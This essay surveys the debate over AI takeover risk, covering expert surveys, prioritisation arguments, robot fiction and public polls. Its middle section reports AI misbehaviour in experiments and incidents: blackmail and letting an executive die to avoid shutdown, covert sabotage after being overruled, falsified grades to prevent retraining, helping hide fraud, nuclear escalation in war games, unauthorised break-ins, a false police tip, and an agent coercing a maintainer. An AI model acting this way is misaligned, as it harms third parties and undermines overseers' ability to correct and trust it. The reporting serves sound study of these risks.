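Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more general reason for doubting a sudden takeover. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it is something like a separate species. Some readers have misunderstood the word "normal", and Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it does not mean mundane or predictable.

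Their main point is that AI can have large effects only as fast as people and organisations change. Suppose an AI diagnoses illnesses better than any doctor. Hospitals still have to test it, insurers have to accept it, and staff have to learn when to overrule it. This can take years, and people can withdraw the system at any stage if it behaves badly. An AI with dangerous goals would start with only the power organisations had given it.

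Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated this view in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, after another year and a half of rapid progress. They take seriously both AI's potential to transform society and the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They think many AI chief executives accept the potential but neglect the bottlenecks, for example by predicting a century of progress within a few years. Anthropic is a partial exception. Conitzer quotes a post on self-improving AI in which the company concedes that extra intelligence can't make elections happen sooner or reveal what a drug does over decades of use. In the same post, Anthropic still encourages work on ways to slow or pause the technology.

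Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences, of which aligning AI is only one. They consider resilience the most neglected. Secure software, backup power and good hospitals would help against terrorists, accidents and rogue AI, so governments could invest in them without first deciding which danger is greatest. This may be the most useful part of their position, because it holds even if they are wrong about how fast AI will change the world.

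In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes six of the original essay's theses. These include the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress faces strict speed limits, and that people can control it well enough without aligning it.

The most serious problem with applying Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to takeover is that a dangerous AI may not need to spread through society first. The company that builds it can immediately use it to design the next system, without waiting for hospitals or insurers to adopt it. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay many of the benefits of AI without delaying this danger. It would still help somewhat, because an escaped AI could operate fewer robots, weapons and power stations. The argument is therefore much stronger for events outside AI companies than for events inside them.

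### Reasons for putting takeover first

The first reason is scale. Most pandemics and wars leave many survivors, whereas the superforecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament implied that about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction. Even if people survived a takeover, they could permanently lose their influence over the future.

Permanence also makes it dangerous to wait for better evidence, because the survivors of a takeover might not be able to rebuild and pass stricter laws, as they can after most disasters. According to *Media Monitor*, Irving expects experts to keep disagreeing about the most basic questions until it is too late to change course, and argues for pausing AI development now. But a dictator with a police force of loyal machines could also be almost impossible to overthrow, and gradual disempowerment could be permanent too. Irreversibility is a good reason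 to put all three above most ordinary disasters, but it doesn't show how to rank them against each other.

Probably the best reason for treating machine takeover differently from the other dangers is that a hostile AI would adapt to whatever people did to stop it. A virus mutates, but it can't read the health ministry's plans and work around them. Terrorists and dictators can adapt, but a sufficiently advanced AI could do so much faster and in many places at once. Irving says the newest and most capable models increasingly conceal their thoughts from humans. If a system can hide its thinking, good behaviour is weaker evidence that it is safe.

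Finally, AI might accelerate its own development by automating AI research, leaving people less time to notice problems and fix them.

### Twenty-five researchers on AI that does AI research

Severin Field, who ran the survey of 111 experts, also worked on interviews about acceleration, reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were at universities, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits.

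Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their reasons were as follows:

| Concern about automated AI research | Interviews that included it |
|---|---|
| It amplifies the other risks from AI | 18 |
| AI develops faster than people can understand or control it | 17 |
| Whoever has it first gains too much power | 6 |
| People lose their jobs or become irrelevant | 6 |
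| Commercial pressure overrides safety | 3 |

None of these categories is a machine seizing power, violently or otherwise, although some interviewees may have had this in mind under the first two. One interviewee said that automated research "just speeds up other threat models". Those include misuse and coups, so acceleration puts takeover ahead of them only if we also assume that a small lead in time matters more against a machine than against a person.

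Ten of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such systems to themselves, and four expected a public release. The figure is higher in the paper's abstract, where 17 of all 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use. By either count, many of these researchers thought the most dangerous progress might happen where outsiders couldn't see it.

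Researchers at frontier companies and academics differed a lot. All the company researchers took the scenarios seriously and said people at work regularly discussed them, and most saw a fairly clear path to automated research. Academics more often saw major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem, and another participant said an academic who raised it might look like "a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture.

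Company researchers may know better than academics, since they have repeatedly seen confident predictions of failure turn out to be wrong. But interviewees noted that strong believers in AI often leave universities for these companies, and some of the more sceptical interviewees thought that companies exaggerate to please investors. Field and colleagues can't separate these explanations for the two groups' different views.

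Their sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe either. The team looked for people who had published on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and found ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts. The 20 out of 25 therefore come from a group of well-informed people, most of whom were already interested in the subject. One author also created the categories alone, and the AI model Claude sorted the transcripts for some of the comparisons.

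Conitzer thinks academics are still somewhat more cautious, but that it has become very hard to name a task that AI researchers are sure AI won't do soon. In October 2026 he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. Members' suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

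Conitzer suspects that some members imagined a much better version of today's AI, which hacks systems and proves theorems, while others imagined AI that runs robot factories by itself or AI whose thinking no human could follow. This difference may also explain much of the disagreement about rankings. Someone who imagines nothing more advanced than a superb hacking tool is likely to worry most about criminals, who look like a much smaller problem to someone who imagines AI that builds its own factories.

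### Unlikely, hard to prevent, or already getting enough attention

People who say takeover shouldn't be a priority may mean that it is unlikely, that nobody can do much about it yet, or that enough people are already working on it. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) complains that colleagues who dismiss AI risk rarely make clear whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it even if it isn't. Chappell thinks urgent research and precautions are justified even if there is only a 1% chance that, within a decade, we will develop technology that humanity might not survive.

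One reader of *AI might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, clearly thought that outcome unlikely, putting the chance of human extinction from any cause within ten years at about one in ten million. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a risk of one in 100,000 per decade, a hundred times the reader's estimate. But no other mammal has tried to build something more intelligent than itself, so the record of other species isn't much of a guide. The post itself gave doom a probability of only a few percent and still called for people to do much more about it.

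Narayanan and Kapoor also think new laws against existential risk would be premature and would aim at the wrong targets, according to a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship. They compare the situation to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Someone could accept this argument and still think the eventual danger is large.

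This argument depends on having time to act later, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect because they reject the idea of a very fast takeoff. If AI research accelerated as sharply as Christiano fears, the right targets might become clear too late to act on them. Their argument about what is worth doing therefore depends partly on a judgement about how likely a very fast takeoff is. Low tractability would also count against some of the other dangers, since Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

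Another reason for putting other dangers first is the belief that misaligned AI already gets enough attention. This probably explains the preference at the 2026 summit for more work on human takeover. But if half of the people working on alignment moved to preventing coups, misaligned AI could become the neglected problem within a year.

### How the order can flip

Which danger comes first depends heavily on the criterion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a machine takeover has a 1% chance of happening this century and would kill all eight billion people, while an engineered virus has a 50% chance of killing one million. Suppose also that another billion dollars would reduce the first risk by one part in 10,000 and the second by a tenth.

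| Criterion (illustrative numbers) | Fatal takeover | Engineered virus | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1% | 50% | Virus |
| Deaths if it happens | 8 billion | 1 million | Takeover |
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 500,000 | Takeover |
| Expected lives saved by the next $1 billion | 8,000 | 50,000 | Virus |

People who agree on all these numbers could still rank the dangers differently, depending on whether they compare expected deaths or the lives that a given sum of money would save. Takeover has 160 times as many expected deaths, but money does more good against the virus because researchers know more about how to stop it. If a billion dollars could reduce the risk of takeover by one part in 1,000, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation, and takeover would rank first on both measures.

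If dangers were ranked only by expected deaths, takeover would still come first unless its probability were below about one in 16,000. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI is far above that threshold, and the forum reader's estimate of one in ten million is far below it. Someone who also counts future generations would put extinction first even at much lower probabilities, because the survivors of a virus that kills a million people can still have descendants.

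### Timothy Gowers weighs the arguments

Gowers came to the question of extinction late and reluctantly. In the summer of 2026, Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. He then founded the institute whose advisory panel Gowers joined. Gowers decided it was time to think harder about the question.

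Part of him had avoided the subject because he feared what it might oblige him to do. He had once declined to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk.

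Gowers thinks of the debate as a series of layers. The bottom layer contains the objections people raise when they first think about the subject, the next contains the standard answers, and so on. He admits that until recently all his own objections came from the bottom layer. In an unreleased conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, he mainly argued that AI could want to kill us only if it had wants, and he doubted that it had any. Russell's coffee-fetching robot is a standard answer to this objection.

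He later read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected. He still does not share their near-certainty, and he describes himself as "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position. He hopes instead that people who dismiss the danger for bottom-layer reasons will realise that there are replies to those reasons, and that they need to respond to those replies.

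Gowers is helping anyway, because he thinks the stakes are high enough and that mathematicians have useful training. Tsimerman himself expects something like an international treaty to do far more for short-term safety than better mathematics. Gowers's figure of eight million lives depends on mathematicians being able to reduce the risk, and nobody yet knows whether they can.

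## What experiments and incidents show about the risk

An AI system that took over by force would have to pursue a goal nobody gave it, resist the people who tried to correct it, and be willing to hurt them. Researchers have seen models do something like each of these, mostly in invented situations designed to provoke such behavior. In 2026 AI agents also broke into the computers of real companies and did limited damage. As far as the published accounts show, nobody was physically hurt, and no system tried to gain lasting control over people.

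### The 2025 blackmail experiments

The best-known experiments come from Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", which means an AI agent working against the people it is supposed to serve. The researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of tests. Other companies' models showed similar patterns.

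In the scenario that came closest to violence, the executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen. An automatic alert would have brought rescuers, but the model could cancel it. Most of the models were willing to do so, which would have left him to die.

The study shows that safety training had not made blackmail impossible, but the 96% figure is no guide to how often an AI assistant in a real office would blackmail its boss. The researchers acknowledged that they had deliberately limited the models' options to failing at their goal or doing harm. The emails also made the affair hard to miss. Language models learn to continue text in plausible ways, and stories that mention a secret affair early on usually come back to it.

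Anthropic now attributes the blackmail largely to online text that portrays AI as evil, and says its newer models no longer do it, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. This is only partly reassuring, because developers can train models to pass a well-known test, and those models may still fail one that nobody has thought of yet.

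### The 2026 follow-up

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran newer models from six companies through simulated jobs. They found four kinds of misconduct, none of which involved physical harm: secretly sabotaging work, helping to cover up fraud, giving false grades, and coaching people to leak confidential information.

In the sabotage scenario, the model worked on an invented research project at an AI company. It had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, but many of them interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told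 the team.

The false grades are the clearest case of a model resisting correction. The researchers showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, such as an order to help with mass surveillance, and asked them to grade whether Sonnet had followed the instruction. The right answer was always no. In one version, the researchers added that "no" answers would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade in 85.6% of 90 attempts at that version. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that an honest grade would protect the refusals, the share fell to 16.7%.

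The transcripts were the same each time, so the model was evidently changing its grades to influence how people trained its successors. People can correct an AI system only if they get honest reports about it, and a model that falsifies grades to avoid helping with surveillance, a motive many readers will sympathise with, could also falsify them for a bad cause. When it had an explicit way to decline the task, Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade far less often, in only 4.4% of attempts, although it mostly declined to grade at all.

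The fraud scenario is better evidence about misuse. A company founder asked the model to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The models that tampered were too obedient, unlike the saboteurs in the other scenario, which were not obedient enough. In a few runs, models made the opposite mistake and warned the investors from the founder's laptop without permission.

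The rates are a poor basis for ranking companies. The team was searching for failures and adjusted each scenario to make particular models fail, so a low rate may only mean that the team had not found a scenario in which that model fails. The models may also have behaved differently because the scenarios looked like tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output described the scenario as a possible test in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs. The results show that several leading models will sometimes override people's decisions, and that one of them often hid it.

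### Language models in command of nuclear weapons

Models have been far more violent in war games. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated to some degree, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. They built up their arms and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues warned that the results depended on their set-up and were not strong evidence of how such agents would act in general.

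Nuclear weapons were used often in the newer games that Kenneth Payne ran at King's College London, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose their actual moves. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The conflict escalated to threats of a strategic strike, one aimed at the enemy's homeland, in 76%.

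| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games) |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne had programmed the game to occasionally replace a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate accidents, and these replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme options. It used nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games without a deadline, but in every game that it would lose if time ran out. A safety test without time pressure would have made it look much more peaceful than it was.

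No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. This casts a little doubt on Goldstein's hope that AI and humanity might bargain their way out of a war, because a bargain usually requires concessions. Payne suggests that training may have left the models unable to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

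But none of this is power-seeking of the kind that could lead to a takeover. The user asks the model to play a national leader in a crisis, and bluffing and threatening are part of that role, just as attacking the enemy king is part of playing chess. Payne's instructions even described one of the leaders as tolerant of risk. Any territory a model gains is imaginary and disappears when the game ends. A model would be gaining real power that nobody had asked it to gain if it tampered with the computer running the game so that nobody could switch it off, but these games were not designed to look for that.

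The war games are more relevant to the danger of accidents. Armies might let language models advise commanders or make decisions, and a model that escalates whenever time is short could start a war by accident. Payne cites earlier work by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China.

The games also show that safety training does not stop models from choosing mass killing when a role calls for it. It is unclear whether they would do the same if they controlled real missiles. Rivera and colleagues did not tell their models that the crisis was simulated, but naming the countries after colours was a fairly strong hint.

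### Attacks on real computers

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described three sets of break-ins by Claude models, and Anthropic (2026) added a fourth in September. Meanwhile, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026). In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) described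 a further group of milder cases.

| Disclosed in 2026 | System | What happened | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Several OpenAI models | Left a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems | Unauthorised access |
| 30 July | Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
| 30 July | Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on a public site | 15 real systems ran it; the model stole a security company's credentials and entered its database |
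| 30 July | Internal Anthropic research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped | Unauthorised access |
| 4 August | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Targeted real people and organisations during AISI's tests | None known |
| 9 September | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January | Unauthorised access |
| 9 October | Claude models | Took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies | "Minimal", according to Anthropic |

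None of these cases involved violence or an attempt to gain lasting control. In every case except the October ones, people were testing the models' hacking skills and had told them to attack something. Anthropic's evaluators had also told Claude it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake meant that it did. The models ran without the safeguards that come with released products.

Anthropic's first account, in July, blamed the break-ins mainly on the test set-up. Claude had apparently attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. It now also blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models kept explaining away evidence that the systems were real.

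The most telling evidence came from rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 attack. When Anthropic's researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their 30% is hard to interpret.

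Mythos 5 also showed instrumental convergence on a small scale. It needed an account to publish its software, so it looked for an email address, a phone number and money to pay for the number. Nobody had told it to acquire money. Like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, the model pursued these things because they were useful for its task.

But this is also roughly what Thorstad would expect, since the model went after the few resources it needed, not power in general. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that Claude had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. It also searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as severe.

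Anthropic was investigating its own product, and its first account was too generous, so it makes sense to treat the second with some caution too. The company has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation with wide access to records and staff.

The AISI cases involved real people more directly. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to win over a volunteer who maintained real open-source software, as part of an attack. The attempts failed and did no known harm, according to a passage from the technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5's actions affected real people and organisations in nine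 of 43 runs. Both accounts can be true, because an AI agent can waste people's time without otherwise harming them.

The October cases were less serious, but at least one was strange. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, in which it claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. It had seen nobody. The tip could have wasted detectives' time or, at worst, drawn suspicion onto an innocent person, but it would be very hard to interpret as an attempt to gain power.

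The closest real-world counterpart to the blackmail experiments happened outside the big companies' tests. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that proposed a change to a widely used piece of software. When a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. No researcher had set up this attempt to coerce a person, but the dispute was over a few lines of code, and the agent's means of coercion was an unpleasant article.

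### The International AI Safety Report

The second *International AI Safety Report*, published on 3 February 2026, is the most authoritative assessment of whether AI systems could escape human control, but it predates these disclosures. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, including working autonomously, which heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, also highlights.

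The break-ins are consistent with this judgement. The report defines loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining it, and people regained control in every case whose outcome is public. For example, the site that hosted Mythos 5's malicious software removed it automatically after about an hour.

However, people took a long time to notice some of the attacks. The fourth Anthropic incident happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the July disclosure, and neither had detected anything. A clear path to regaining control is little help if people don't know they have lost it. By the autumn, the systems were also more capable than the ones the experts had assessed, so the report's reassurance about "current" systems is more out of date than its publication date suggests.

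### Whose estimates changed

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic reached a similar view in a later assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The company did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals, but had seen it misbehave to complete tasks.

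Anthropic wrote that the break-ins had changed its view of how severe the consequences of such misbehaviour could be, but it did not think it had found a new kind of misalignment. Its revised view concerns the damage a reckless system can do, and such a system is still quite different from one that is trying to take control.

Researchers can consider today's models low-risk and still be greatly alarmed about later ones, because a more capable system can be more dangerous even if it misbehaves no more often. Evan Hubinger, one of the internal reviewers of the 2025 sabotage report, still considered current risks low when he warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone. Paul Christiano pointed to AI's mathematical results when he raised his own estimates that autumn.

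The incidents are weak evidence against some sceptics' views. The superforecasters who examined Carlsmith's argument expected people to defeat power-seeking AI, so a series of break-ins that people found and stopped gives them little reason to reconsider. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate were waiting to see harmful power-seeking or AI that can copy itself. The 2026 cases include some harm, but Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to copy itself out of its test environment.

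The incidents should raise someone's estimate of takeover risk only to the extent that they are more likely in a world heading for takeover than in a safe one. A person who starts with a 5% estimate has odds of 1 to 19. If reckless hacking by AI agents is twice as likely in the dangerous world, the odds become 2 to 19 and the estimate rises to about 9.5%. If careless testing would produce such hacking almost as often in the safe world, making it only 1.2 times as likely in the dangerous one, the estimate rises to about 5.9%. Someone who already expected AI agents to behave like this by 2026, and included that in their 5%, has no reason to change their estimate.

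## How robot-uprising stories shape the debate

Stories about machines that turn on their makers are older than the electronic computer. Researchers on both sides of the debate refer to them, often to complain. The stories give a misleading picture of what worried researchers fear, but there is little evidence that they have changed what researchers, voters or governments believe.

### From Čapek to *The Terminator*

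The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, taking it from *robota*, which means forced labour. His robots are artificial workers made of something like flesh, and they do the world's work until a scientist makes some of them more like people. They then revolt and kill every human except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. By then people have stopped having children because nobody needs human labour, so the play contains an early version of gradual disempowerment as well as a violent takeover.

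Newspapers found a pilot model of Alan Turing's ACE, an early computer, "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb", according to Oxford University Press (2018). One article imagined humans dying out as "victims of their own brain products", and others predicted that thinking machines would take people's jobs.

Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots turn on their makers. He called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex" and thought it irrational. From 1942 his fictional robots followed three built-in laws, the first of which forbade them to harm people. Many of the stories are about unexpected effects of these laws. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that manage the world economy take over without force by following their instructions. They calculate that humanity is better off under their control, so they quietly push their opponents out of important jobs.

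In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends robots to hunt the survivors. In the 1991 sequel, a character explains that Skynet attacked after its operators tried to switch it off. Stuart Russell's example of the coffee-fetching robot is similar: the robot resists being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee. But the films are remembered more for a metal skeleton with red eyes than for Skynet's motive.

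### What the stories have in common

*Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming useless. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will stop needing each other. They hope to gain power over others but fear a machine uprising.

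In robot stories, each hope depends on people keeping control and turns into a fear when they lose it. A robot army gives its owner power while it obeys, and becomes an uprising when it stops obeying. A dictator with loyal machines and a machine revolt are therefore two versions of the same story, although researchers treat them as separate risks that compete for funding.

Fear of a robot uprising is more common in some cultures than others. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) presents a review, written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, of why Western stories mostly show hyper-aggressive machines like the Terminator. In Japanese fiction, intelligent machines are more often friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon.

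If friendly robot stories reassured researchers, those who grew up with them might be expected to worry less. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than others. But this group covers much more than Japan, and its members may have watched plenty of Hollywood films, so the finding is only a weak reason to doubt that fiction sets researchers' estimates.

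Uprising stories mislead in part because they usually give the villain a human-like body. They do this partly because a film needs something to show. Real AI includes systems spread across many places and embedded in other systems, as the Royal Society (2017) pointed out. The rogue agents in Paul Christiano's scenario are copies of a program running in data centres, so guarding the streets against walking robots would not stop them.

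Fictional machines also tend to hate people, often from the moment they become conscious. The argument from instrumental convergence requires neither hatred nor consciousness.

People can also win the war in such films, because an audience needs somebody to cheer for. Simon Goldstein's model of war allows for a fairly even fight, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to face no serious resistance.

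Most of these errors would make a takeover look less dangerous than worried researchers think it is. Someone who believes a takeover requires a hateful, conscious machine with an army of robots can see that no such machine exists and stop worrying. But films also make a takeover easy to picture, and people tend to overrate dangers they can picture easily. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

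An arts and humanities researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* admired the "wonderful stories" in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, but warned that a risk that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one.

### How researchers use the stories

Some sceptics mention the films as examples of what does not worry them. One respondent told O'Donovan and colleagues that the real danger was people's use of "stupid" AI, not a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario". (HAL 9000 is the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.) Another complained that people either overhype AI or see it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie", when they only need to understand it about as well as they understand a washing machine. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called Terminator scenarios a large distraction from real issues, according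 to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Zador and LeCun also refer to *The Terminator* in the title of their essay arguing that AI would have no drive to dominate.

A danger's resemblance to a film is not evidence against it. Jules Verne wrote about people travelling to the Moon a century before anyone did. Sceptics have a better argument, that people could fear robot uprisings even if there were no danger, because they have seen so many in films. This is a good reason to discount a vague feeling of dread, but it doesn't answer an explicit argument like Joseph Carlsmith's.

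Researchers who worry about AI often dislike robot-uprising films as much as those who don't. Russell wrote in 2014 that the main concern is that machines will be very good at making decisions, not that they will mysteriously become conscious. If a machine has the wrong aims, being better at making decisions makes the results worse. This version of the concern leaves out nearly everything recognisable from *The Terminator*.

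Several people who warn about AI risk have also told stories about it. In 2017 Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which unknown attackers use tiny armed drones to murder students and politicians. The film is about people misusing machines rather than machines rebelling. Yudkowsky and Soares put a takeover story in their book, and the AI Futures Project presented its forecast, *AI 2027*, as a detailed scenario. Stories make an abstract argument easier to follow, but each added detail makes the story more convincing and less likely to come true. Readers who judge the risk by how believable one scenario feels may end up too worried, or may dismiss the risk because a single detail seems silly.

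### Whether the public has misunderstood

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of AI researchers attributed the public's concerns about AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The question included nothing about films and covered every future risk, including unemployment. The answers also don't show whether researchers thought the public overestimated or underestimated those risks. Because people can fear a real danger for mistaken reasons, a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 10% could have chosen the same answer as one who put it at zero.

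Americans seem to fear rogue machines less than people who misuse AI, which suggests that films aren't the main source of public concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Researchers ranked the two in the same order in the surveys by Grace and colleagues and by O'Donovan and colleagues.

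British answers are similar. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their worldwide sample of researchers with a 2023 survey of the UK public by the Office for National Statistics. Both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime from a list of negative effects. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, a concern far removed from a robot uprising.

The two groups disagreed much more about the benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public, and 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. A 2025 Pew Research Center comparison that included 1,013 AI experts also found the experts more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

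Still, when pollsters ask directly about extinction, the public sounds far more worried than most researchers. SmarterArticles reports two such polls, one by YouGov for Yahoo News and one by Public First for Politico. The table compares them with the Quinnipiac results and a poll that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe for the Associated Press in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

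| Poll of US adults | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to become too advanced for humans to control | 63% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, including 17% "almost certain" |
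| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |

The Yahoo result is the hardest to reconcile with researchers' answers. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance, as the median researcher did in 2023, would hardly call it "somewhat likely". The Politico result fits better, because a 5% chance of everyone dying could reasonably count as a "moderate" or even a "significant" risk. Quinnipiac asked only whether people were concerned about something that "could potentially" happen, and a person could say yes with an estimate well below 1%.

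None of these questions gave the odds of other rare events for comparison. Providing those odds drastically lowered estimates in the study by Karger and colleagues. The 53% may therefore mostly show that people express strong unease when a pollster gives them a word scale. The questions also didn't specify force. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* comes closer to deliberate violence. It reported in September 2026 that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, though harm could mean anything from a stolen password to a massacre.

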